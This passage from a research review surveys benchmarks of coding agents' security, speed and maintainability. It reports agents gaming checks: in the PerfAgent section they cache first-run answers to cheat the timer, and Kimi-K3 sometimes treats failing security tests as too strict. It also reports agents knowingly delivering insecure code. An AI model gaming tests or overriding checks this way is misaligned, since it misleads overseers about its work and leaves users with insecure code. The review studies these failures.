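They did worst when security depended on a policy missing from the specification, such as which data to withhold or which addresses a server should refuse to contact. On tasks about exposed information, 1 of 144 attempts succeeded, and on tasks about refusing unsafe addresses, 3 of 126 did.

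In one of these tasks, the agent had to restore part of the settings for a tool that reports on software components. One setting was a password. All six models treated it like the neighbouring settings, so the tool printed the password in reports that its users publish.

The field was called a password, and anyone who thought about the report's readers would have left it out. The test could still be called unfair, because the specification included this group of settings in the report and Wu and colleagues had switched off the tools that let an agent ask its user a question. A programmer at a company could have asked. The requirement is harder to infer in another case, where a server had to read the file at an address the user supplies. There the benchmark itself creates the specification failure, because the correct solution refuses any file outside one directory and the specification doesn't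 mention that limit.

Other failures had different causes. The experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project from memory, including its vulnerability. Kimi-K3 implemented only what the specification stated, and when its own tests exposed a security problem, it sometimes treated the test as too strict. The lack of a stated security requirement can't be the whole explanation, because the code for most tasks stayed insecure even when Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking for security.

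### BaxBench: small servers written from scratch

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler et al., 2025) asks models to write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios, such as a forum and a calculator, with 14 programming frameworks. The prompt describes exactly which requests the backend must handle but, by default, doesn't mention security. Experts wrote a set of attacks for each scenario, and a program counts as secure only if all of them fail.

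OpenAI's o1 wrote working code for 62 per cent of tasks, the most of any model. On average across the models, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. o3-mini had the highest share of tasks with code that both worked and was secure. *BaxBench* gives that share as 37 per cent in a chart and 35 per cent in the caption below it.

Security didn't require much more code. Secure programs were about 5 per cent longer than exploitable ones on average, and about 15 per cent longer for the calculator, where the easiest solution is to run whatever the user types as code. Vero and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside an agent that could run and revise its work. Functional success rose from 53.6 to 59.5 per cent, but the joint score for function and security fell from 32.9 to 31.8.

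All these scores depend on how good the attacks are. Vero and colleagues' attacks missed many insecure programs, although their own check had suggested that the attacks were nearly complete. In that check, they ran a commercial code scanner on the 237 working programs by o1, and it correctly flagged only 7 that the attacks had missed. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had an AI system write new attacks for the same scenarios, and these exposed more than twice as many insecure solutions. As Herley's argument implies, surviving the first set of attacks had not shown that a program was secure.

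Newer models do better on the original attacks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a run without a security reminder in which 26 of 28 programs worked and 17 were also secure. That is a joint score of 61 per cent, but with so few programs the true rate could plausibly be from about 42 to 76 per cent.

### SusVibes: features that people once wrote insecurely

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from Python projects that first appeared in December 2025. Human programmers had written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The agent receives the project without the feature, along with a request to add it that does not mention security. The reference solutions change 175 lines on average.

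Claude 4 Sonnet, running in an agent framework called SWE-agent, had the highest functional score, at 57.0 per cent, but only 11.8 per cent of its solutions also passed the security tests. No combination of model and framework passed both kinds of test more than 12.9 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues added a general reminder to every prompt to follow good security practice, so the prompts were not completely silent about security.

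Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has since run the SusVibes tasks on newer models, again with an instruction to follow good practice. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists 21 combinations up to the end of May 2026, with a best joint score of 24.0 per cent. By September, according to Haynes (2026) in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best joint score, at 37.4 per cent, and a functional score of 87.2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra followed with a joint score of 34.1 per cent and a functional score of 82.1 per cent.

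The functional tests still gave little help in finding the secure solutions. Of the 156 solutions by Fable 5.1 that passed them, 67 were secure. One of these fixed a compiler by putting two steps in the order that a memory check needs. If a programmer swaps the steps back, every functional test still passes. Haynes estimates that reviewing all 156 solutions, at half an hour each, would cost about $7,800 in engineering time, compared with $672 to run the agent. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the functional tests alone can't show which 67 solutions are secure.

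The ranking also depends on how Endor Labs handles solutions that a model seems to remember from the real fix. The company removes these from the score, and an AI model judges the suspicious cases (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). If the removed solutions were included, Claude Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 by 46.4 to 41.3 per cent. The software around the model also affects the score. Claude Fable 5 scored 19.6 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code but 29 per cent in the rival product Cursor (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5, take two*).

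### Why the rates differ so much

The table gives the best joint score from each source, except for the 2026 BaxBench row, which is a single run.

| Benchmark and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 25% | 28% |
| BaxBench in 2025, o3-mini | 61% | 37% | 61% |
| BaxBench in 2026, one run of 28 programs | 93% | 61% | 65% |
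| SusVibes, original study, Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 13% | 35% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87% | 37% | 43% |

The security company Veracode got a higher figure in its own tests of over 100 models on 80 tasks. GPT-5 Mini passed 72 per cent of the tasks for security, according to Watson (2025), in *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate*.

Much of the variation probably comes from the choice of tasks. SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark take their tasks from the exact places where real projects had a security hole. Wu and colleagues also favoured public vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many lines and files in large projects. BaxBench uses small applications, with about two types of request each. The mix of weaknesses also matters. Scores within Wu and colleagues' study ranged from 34 per cent on memory safety to under 1 per cent on exposed information,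 so a benchmark with more memory errors and fewer unstated policies would have given the same models a higher score.

The models also differ in age. Wu and colleagues tested Fable 5, and in Endor Labs' tests the joint score in Claude Code nearly doubled between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Newer models would therefore probably score higher than Wu and colleagues' 25 per cent on the same tasks.

### What 25 per cent says about ordinary code

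Because every scenario contains a known weakness, the 25 per cent figure doesn't estimate how much of an agent's everyday code is secure. That estimate would also depend on how often ordinary tasks contain such a weakness, which the benchmark doesn't measure. If one task in 20 did, and 72 per cent of the agent's working solutions to those tasks were insecure, as with Claude Fable 5, then about 3.6 per cent of its working solutions overall would contain such a hole. Even at that rate, a system assembled from 100 working solutions would have about a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one hole, if the risks were independent.

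The benchmark may also overestimate how secure the agents' code is. Its security tests check for the weakness that the original project had, so a solution can pass them and still contain a different weakness.

Wu and colleagues didn't give human programmers the same tasks, so we can't conclude from their study that agents write less secure code than people do. We can't use the original programmers for comparison, because the benchmark was built from publicly known vulnerabilities, which are mistakes someone had already made. Few of the freelancers in the password experiment added security without being asked, but that experiment covered only one well-known problem. Programmers given Wu and colleagues' specifications might do much better than the agents or hardly better.

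Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose Qwen3.8-Max was one of the six models and also helped write the tests and specifications. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this gave it an advantage, since it finished in the middle of the group. That isn't strong evidence, because it might have finished lower if it hadn't been involved. Such a bias could change the order of the models, but it would not easily explain why the other five also wrote so much working but insecure code.

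## Experiments that ask for the quality: specification failure or capability failure

Coding agents often leave out security that nobody requested, as most of the students and freelancers did with password storage. To find out why, researchers repeat the task and explicitly ask for security. If the same model then provides it, the original omission was a specification failure. If it still doesn't, the cause may be a capability failure or, as with the freelancer who knowingly submitted Base64, a lack of effort.

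### Reminders to write secure code

Wu and colleagues reran their 450 tasks on four of the six models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". For three of the models, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points, while the share that worked barely changed. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had written the least working code. If security had diverted effort from function, the share that worked should have fallen. The result fits early stopping better, since the three models could evidently add security without giving up function.

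The code for most tasks was still insecure, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the models lack secure-coding knowledge. That explanation is plausible for memory safety and file paths, where only about half of the solutions were working and secure even with the reminder. It is less convincing for exposed information and unsafe addresses, where that share stayed very low. A request for "secure" code doesn't specify which addresses a particular server must refuse, so the request still left out part of the requirement.

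The developers of BaxBench, in which models write small servers, publish results for three prompts. One doesn't mention security, one asks the model to follow security best practices, and an "oracle" prompt names the weaknesses that the hidden attacks will exploit. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
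|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Oracle reminder | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

The general reminder gained 10 points, compared with 12.5 for the oracle reminder. The model therefore already had knowledge of most of the relevant weaknesses and mainly needed a reminder that security mattered. BaxBench calls the oracle prompt unrealistic because a client would have to foresee every weakness.

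### How Farinha selected and delivered security requirements

A client who can't foresee the weaknesses could give the agent a standard set of requirements instead. Pedro Farinha, who works for a Portuguese security company, tested this in the same paper with a manual he had written. The manual sorts applications into three levels of criticality and states which requirements apply at each. Farinha put the requirements into a database that a coding agent can query.

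The agent sends the text of its task and a risk level, which Farinha fixed at the middle level throughout. A selector matches words in the task to families of requirements, such as input validation, and returns the requirements with their identifiers. The selector has no access to the benchmark's tests, and its output contains no code.

Some of the requirements are very general. For a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, one required only controlled failure and error messages that reveal nothing to the client. That requirement didn't mention a limit, but the agent cited it as the reason for refusing any position above 100,000. The benchmark passed both this version and the one the agent wrote without the requirements, which had no limit and, when a test asked for number 10¹⁵, ran until the grader stopped it after 60 seconds.

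Farinha used two benchmarks. On DualGauge, the agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 59 short Python programs with and without the requirements, and another AI model judged the test results. On BaxBench, a separate agent retrieved the requirements for 28 servers and kept those it considered relevant, typically 18 of 39. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote each server in a single attempt, and the benchmark tested it with attacks.

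| Measure | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passes all security tests | 26 of 59 (44.1%) | 46 of 59 (78.0%) |
| DualGauge: passes all functional tests | 25 of 59 (42.4%) | 20 of 59 (33.9%) |
| DualGauge: passes both | 12 of 59 (20.3%) | 18 of 59 (30.5%) |
| BaxBench: works | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench: works and is secure | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
| BaxBench: secure share of working code | 65% | 86% |

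The security gain on DualGauge is large and statistically significant. The rise from 65 to 86 per cent on BaxBench overstates the improvement, because it came mainly from five fewer servers working. Only one more server was both working and secure. Among the servers that the benchmark could fully attack both with and without the requirements, four were insecure only without them and none were insecure only with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

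The joint measure of function and security did not improve significantly on either benchmark. The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. With 28 servers, it had only about a 14 per cent chance of detecting a gain as large as the one BaxBench reported from the oracle reminder. When Farinha ran the oracle reminder himself, 23 of the 28 servers worked and were secure.

### Stricter code that fails the functional tests

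Six servers that had worked without the requirements failed with them. Two had ordinary mistakes, such as using a library that wasn't installed. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registered a user with the password "pass1". Another refused to start because the benchmark's secret was only 11 characters long. The remaining two rejected requests with an unexpected field or without a label for the data format.

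Whether such code is wrong depends on what the client wants. A shop whose customers already have five-character passwords would be right to complain about the new login page. But the specification didn't require the server to accept those passwords, and many security engineers would reject them. Farinha took servers that Claude Code had written for BaxBench and retested them with longer passwords, longer secrets and valid card numbers. With one programming framework, 20 of the servers written with the requirements then worked and were secure, compared with 17 of those written without them. With another framework, both counts were 19. He chose the new values after seeing the original results, so the retest supports his explanation but doesn't confirm it.

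On DualGauge, 17 of the 23 programs that newly passed the security tests failed at least one functional test. Farinha, the only person to classify these failures, attributes seven to stricter code, four to details the task never stated, four to the test environment and two to mistakes by the model.

He also wrote the manual, which no outside expert has reviewed. He had tried 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks while refining the agent's instructions. Each program came from a single attempt, although identical runs can give different results. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) repeated 560 combinations of vulnerability and setup three times each, and 22 per cent gave secure code in some runs and insecure code in others.

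Farinha also left out BaxBench's general reminder, so his experiment can't show whether a detailed list works better than just asking for secure code. For one server, none of the 41 requirements mentioned search patterns that take extremely long to run on malicious input. The code written with the list was vulnerable to that attack, but the code written with the oracle reminder, which names this weakness, withstood it.

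### Insecure code from agents that know better

Some insecure code comes from models that can write the secure version. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), a general request for security substantially improved the standalone programs that all three agents wrote. Inside existing C and C++ projects, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the security tests every time when the surrounding code was secure, but only 68.0 per cent of the time when it was insecure. Telling agents to follow the project's conventions widened the gap. A team might reasonably give that instruction to keep the code maintainable, and so spread an old vulnerability into new code.

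Agents may also recognise a risk and still deliver insecure code, as *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* found in 90 of 434 runs (20.7 per cent). Asking for "production-ready" work reduced failures caused by unstated security rules from 24.2 to 6.1 per cent, but failures caused by explicitly insecure instructions rose from 8.3 to 25.0 per cent. A general request for quality therefore didn't reliably override a specific insecure instruction.

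### Asking for code that is easier to maintain

In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve existing Python code without changing what it does. They took 188 tasks from changes that real projects had merged, such as adding descriptions and data types to the functions in a file. They then wrote 92 rules that a computer can check. One forbids code that catches every possible error without naming any, and another limits a function's complexity score to 10. Agents received the developer's aim but not the rules.

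Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 preserved the program's behaviour most often, but only 70.0 per cent of its valid outputs passed the functional checks. All 188 human versions passed, although Xue and colleagues had used those versions to validate the checks. Pass rates also depended heavily on the agent software around the model. GPT-4.1 passed 66.3 per cent of the time in Aider and 4.8 per cent in mini-SWE-agent.

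Xue and colleagues scored the outputs that passed by how much they raised the percentage of rules satisfied:

| Group of rules | Human version | Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Range across eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation (19 rules) | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 0.0 to 8.1 |
| Error handling (12) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| Use of libraries (22) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | −1.1 to 2.1 |
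| Coding style (25) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| Logic (14) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 to 1.3 |

Some agents beat the human average in the first four groups, but none did in logic, which covers problems such as deeply nested conditions. The difference in logic is slight, with averages of 1.5 and 1.3 points. Satisfying one more of the 14 logic rules adds about 7 points, so these averages suggest that most versions, including human ones, left the logic score unchanged.

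The human versions were also unusually good by this measure, because Xue and colleagues kept only changes that had raised the score. Of the roughly 227,000 file changes they collected, 6,775 had raised it. On these rules, the better agents come close to selected human work when asked for an improvement, though they break the program more often. The experiment did not test agents on the same code without such a request, so it can't show how much asking helped.

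### Asking for faster code

In performance benchmarks, the task is to make software faster. In the GSO benchmark, an agent receives a software project and a script that uses it, and must make the script run faster without altering the project's behaviour. According to Epoch AI's *GSO*, the agent passes if it achieves at least 95 per cent of a human programmer's speedup. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* lists results on the benchmark's 102 tasks for 21 models and settings. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest score, 44.1 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.

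An agent that achieves 90 per cent of the human speedup fails the task, so these scores hide many near misses. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined GSO and SWE-fficiency, a similar benchmark with 498 tasks. The researchers reran the human solutions on four types of machine and kept the 450 tasks where the speedup held up. At least one of ten agents made the program faster on 449 of these tasks, and at least one matched the human speedup on 384.

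Individual agents do well on typical tasks too. On SWE-fficiency, Claude Opus 4.6's median speedup was 1.006 times the human's, yet its official score was 0.155, where 1 means parity. The score is the harmonic mean of r, the agent's speedup relative to the human's, so it equals the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/r. A task with the minimum r of 0.001 adds as much to that sum as 1,000 tasks at parity. Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst tasks made up 58.5 to 82.8 per cent of the sum, depending on the agent.

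In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without using a human solution as the target. They gave each of 16 agents 32 scientific programs to speed up, with eight hours per task. A correct program scores the fraction of running time it saves, so one that runs twice as fast earns 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 67.4 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 59.4 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 49.2 per cent. The provider's safety filters stopped three of Opus 5.5's runs, which counted as zero and lowered its average.

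Of the 512 programs, 472 were correct, but only 346 of those were at least 1.25 times faster. In about a quarter of attempts, the agent kept the program working but made little or no progress on speed, which it had been asked to improve. Sonnet 5.5 reached that speedup on all 32 tasks, so it was achievable. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) also found that correctness was rarely the obstacle, since 94.3 per cent of the steps in its optimisation tasks passed the functional checks.

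Agents also tend to stop too soon. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed in *PerfAgent* that agents often finish once the tests pass and the program is noticeably faster. *PerfAgent* made GPT-5.1 continue for up to five rounds on GSO. After each round, the model received test results, the measured speed and a report on which parts of the program took the most time.

| Method | Matches the human on GSO |
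|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 19.6% |
| Agent with instructions for finding slow code | 16.7% |
| Up to five rounds, with only the speed reported | 29.4% |
| Up to five rounds, with speed, tests and slow code reported | 39.2% |

These figures exclude solutions that cheated the timer. Running the ordinary agent five times and using the hidden tests to pick its best result gave only 26.5 per cent, at almost four times the cost of the full method. So the model could have done better on many of the tasks where it stopped. On an easier set of tasks from SWE-fficiency, instructions alone did help, raising the rate from 26 to 44 per cent, but the full method reached 74 per cent.

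Agents can also improve a program's measured speed without making the program faster. When Deng and colleagues reported the average time over repeated runs, agents often stored the answer from the first run and returned it in later ones. Timing only the first run reduced suspected cheats from 18 to 3 in 100 tasks. GSO now penalises such tricks, and *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) also found shortcuts behind some large speedups.

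### Teams of agents with a goal that nobody owns

A stated quality can still be lost when several agents share the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had single agents and teams of nine build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so each team had to choose between them. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers, all running on the same model.

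With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most 5 points for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, capability didn't predict the gap, and Mythos Preview had the smallest one.

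The model and the goals were the same in both conditions, so neither a missing requirement nor a lack of ability explains the difference. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of it to diffusion of responsibility. In teams, agents were less likely to test the complete program, notice missed patients and try to fix the problem. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task, but less on the news task. An AI model with access to each run's outcome identified the behaviours from the agents' transcripts, so the outcomes might have influenced its labels.

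Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one programmer responsible for that safety, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the share of caught sepsis cases by 26 percentage points on average. A safety specification written by the manager raised it by 15 points, but the specification alone did not help consistently across models and tasks. The two together raised it by 32 points. The specification seems to have made each programmer more cautious without leading anyone to test the complete program.

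Because the two goals conflicted, catching more patients meant spending more. The safety lead changed which goal the team sacrificed, so the result doesn't prove that a lead would improve a quality without sacrificing another goal. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. Still, the result suggests that appointing a lead might remedy problems such as the two mismatched login messages, which nobody was responsible for comparing.

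### How much of each gap a request closes

Comparing security scores with and without a request for security gives a rough minimum for specification failure. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the three models that gained from the reminder had originally written working code for 87 to 89 per cent of the tasks, but secure, working code for only 21 to 25 per cent. The reminder closed between a fifth and a third of that gap. On BaxBench, the general reminder closed a third of the gap for Claude Opus 4.5, and naming the weaknesses closed about two-fifths. On DualGauge's short programs, Farinha's requirements made 23 of the 33 insecure programs secure (70 per cent), whether or not they worked.

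Capability failure can account for at most the rest, and probably less, because the rest also includes rules missing even from the reminder, flaws copied from nearby code, and risks that an agent noticed but did not act on.

In these performance benchmarks, agents are always asked for speed, so the scores measure what they can do rather than what they do unprompted. Kadam found no link between a model's capability and the efficiency of its code, yet GSO scores have risen steeply with newer models. This hints that models can write faster code than they usually do, although the two studies used different tasks and measures. Since all the agents on Accelerate Bench were asked for speed, the large differences between them point to differences in capability. Stopping early matters too, since half of GPT-5.1's eventual successes in Deng and colleagues' study came only with further rounds and better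 feedback.

SWE-NFI suggests that the better agents can make routine improvements, such as adding documentation and error handling. Its logic scores are too low and too close together to show how well the agents can restructure code. None of these experiments included a request for a more usable product, so they don't show what causes poor usability.

### What stating a quality costs

Asking for security in general terms reduced functionality only slightly in both Wu and colleagues' tests and BaxBench's published results. More detailed requests reduced it more. BaxBench's oracle reminder lowered the share of working programs by 5 points, and Farinha's requirements lowered it by 18, largely because they made the code stricter. Zhao and colleagues kept their security prompts simple and noted that optimising them for security might make agents' functional results worse.

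Automatic feedback can reduce functional success far more. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave models the warnings from a program that scans code for security problems. On one set of tasks, the best method for each model raised the share of programs that worked and triggered no warnings from 10–19 per cent to 47–58 per cent. But every method reduced functional success, by 2.7 to 71.2 percentage points. In the worst case, only 1.4 per cent of the programs still worked.

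Some drawbacks don't appear in functional tests. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), a paragraph of security requirements reduced reported security problems by about a third across 400 AI-built web applications. But the agents chose and installed outside libraries to supply the requested features, and these libraries can have vulnerabilities that a reviewer who reads only the generated code won't see.

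## Maintainability: expert review and the cost of the next change

A team wants code that it can easily change later, and the rules in SWE-NFI are only a proxy for that. Researchers can judge it more directly by asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept the code, or by making a further change and seeing whether it succeeds.

Maintainers can apply conventions that nobody has written down, while a further change gives an actual result, though only for that one change.

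### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty tests, and the agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each pull request or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it.

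Maintainers often disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. On this scale, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points below their scores on the hidden tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

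Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It could also be slightly off if some maintainers recognised a patch from their own project's history, because that would inflate the 68 per cent and make the agents look worse.

Only part of the gap concerns maintainability. Maintainers who requested changes gave one of three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two are functional faults that the hidden tests missed. METR charts the reasons for each model without stating the percentages, so all we can tell is that quality accounts for at most 24.2 points. Even a rejection for quality may concern style that would hardly affect the next change.

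The chart shows how the reasons for failure shifted between models. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often, and many more of its failures were for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

METR does not claim that agents cannot write code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems, which would make them specification failures. But METR also made the agents' job easier by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so newer models may do better.

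### The same next task from two starting points

A maintainer's opinion can't show whether agent code actually makes later work harder. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with a method called CodeThread, which turns one benchmark task into two:

1. The researchers take a project as it stood before a programmer fixed some issue. They delete the contents of the functions involved and keep the functions' names and inputs.
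2. An AI model describes what the missing code did, and a coding agent writes it again.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests for old behaviour and still fails the tests for the issue. It then does the same job as the human code, as far as the tests can tell.
4. The agent fixes the original issue twice, starting once from its own version and once from the human version.

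The same model makes the final change both times and the same hidden tests grade it, so the only planned difference is who wrote the starting code. The experiment covered four models and four benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent started from agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
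|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points, rose in three and stayed the same in one. The FeatBench figures mean little because they cover only 16 tasks. Claude's gain there is one task, and GPT-5's loss is two. GPT-5's results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are a more interesting exception, because they hardly depended on the starting code.

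The average effect was modest. The full results for every model and benchmark add up to about 2,560 pairs of attempts. Agents succeeded about 53 per cent of the time when they started from human code and 48 per cent when they started from agent code. The starting code changed the outcome in 454 pairs, fewer than a fifth of the total, and in 64.3 per cent of those the agent succeeded only from the human code.

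Each agent made only one attempt from each starting point, so some of the 454 differences must be due to chance. But chance differences should split about evenly between the starting points, so a split of nearly two to one is strong evidence of a real effect, even though the same task can appear up to four times, once for each model.

The loss was larger for bigger jobs. Success fell by an average of 8.2 points on tasks that restructured existing code, 6.3 on new features and 4.1 on bug fixes.

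### Why complexity scores did not explain the difference

Patel and colleagues compared the human and agent versions on four standard measures of complexity, including cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function) and the number of executable lines. None of the differences in the starting code helped to predict which version would lead to a successful fix, as they should have if agent code were harder to extend because it was more tangled.

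The odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high when the two versions handled bad input or errors differently. The odds were also higher when the agent wrote more code for the second change when it started from its own version than when it started from the human one.

Suppose a function in the shop's website looks up a customer's delivery address. If there is no address, the human's version stops with an error, while the agent's version returns a blank. Both pass the existing tests because no test covers a missing address. The shop later wants the website to ask for an address whenever the lookup fails. A programmer who expects an error writes code to catch it, but with the agent's version that code never runs, and the shop prints a blank label.

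An AI model classified these differences, and a person who checked 50 of its labels found 48 in the correct group. However, error handling explains only part of the gap. Among cases where only the human version led to success and the agent's version had behaved differently, the AI judge attributed 20.6 per cent of the failures to that difference and found 74.4 per cent unrelated to it. Nobody has established what caused the unrelated failures.

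The result also raises doubts about whether CodeThread measures only maintainability. Programmers wrote the tests for the second change against the human version. If one of those tests relies on an error that the human version raises, the agent's version can fail even if it is just as easy to change. The failure would then come from a functional difference in the agent's first patch that the old tests missed. The models may also have seen the human code and its published fix in training, which would make the human version easier for them to extend.

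### Longer chains of changes

CodeThread makes only one further change, so it can't show whether problems build up. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build 36 programs over a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add two more programming languages, more sophisticated searches, automatic fixes and then another three languages. An agent that assumes Python everywhere in its first version will have to rewrite much of it. At each stage the agent has its earlier code but not the conversation in which it wrote that code.

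None of the 15 models completed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 per cent of stages. This measure is harsh because tests from earlier stages carry over, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. When only the tests new to each stage are counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 per cent.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

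mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Here CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity. Erosion is the fraction of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has five functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each, and one with a CC of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a mass of 20 each and the large one has 200, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. Verbosity averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the projects. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs and in 53 per cent of the projects' histories. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to a program's main function, which grew from 38 to 240 lines.

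The comparison with human projects is loose. Many of these projects have had years of review, and a single recorded change may be a few lines, whereas each stage of SlopCodeBench adds a whole feature. The Python projects are useful for showing what maintained code looks like, but less so for judging how fast agents degrade code.

It is also unclear how much the erosion matters. The share of stages at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent as the problems progressed. Poor structure may have contributed, but the later stages may also be harder. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give agents well-structured code at the later stages and compare the results. CodeThread makes that kind of comparison and found that complexity scores predicted almost nothing.

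Asking for better code helped considerably. When Orlanski and colleagues listed wasteful habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the human projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Much of the poor structure was therefore a specification failure. But the code still deteriorated at about the same rate from stage to stage, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved.

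With this prompt, GPT-5.5 also passed all the tests at 9.2 per cent of stages, down from 14.8 per cent without it. The model seems to have shifted effort from function to quality, but GPT-5.3 Codex showed no such drop. The figures without the prompt come from each model's best run, which biases the comparison against the prompt.

### Rebuilding months of real development

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 stretches of development from 68 Python projects, averaging 233 days each. Agents start from the earlier version of a project and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the later version's tests. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent, running on the same model, changes the code to meet them.

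The score after each round depends on how many tests pass. If a project starts with 100 passing tests and should end with 150, reaching 130 scores 0.6, because the agents have gained 30 of the 50 additional passing tests needed. Dropping to 90 scores −0.1. The overall score can give later rounds more weight, on the theory that well-structured code makes later changes easier for an agent.

Agents often introduced regressions, changes that make a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models avoided them in fewer than a quarter of the histories, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. On the histories that agents completed, their patches changed fewer lines than the human programmers' and followed surface conventions better for 15 of the 20 models. But all 20 did worse than the humans on the maintainability index, a formula that combines measures such as size and complexity.

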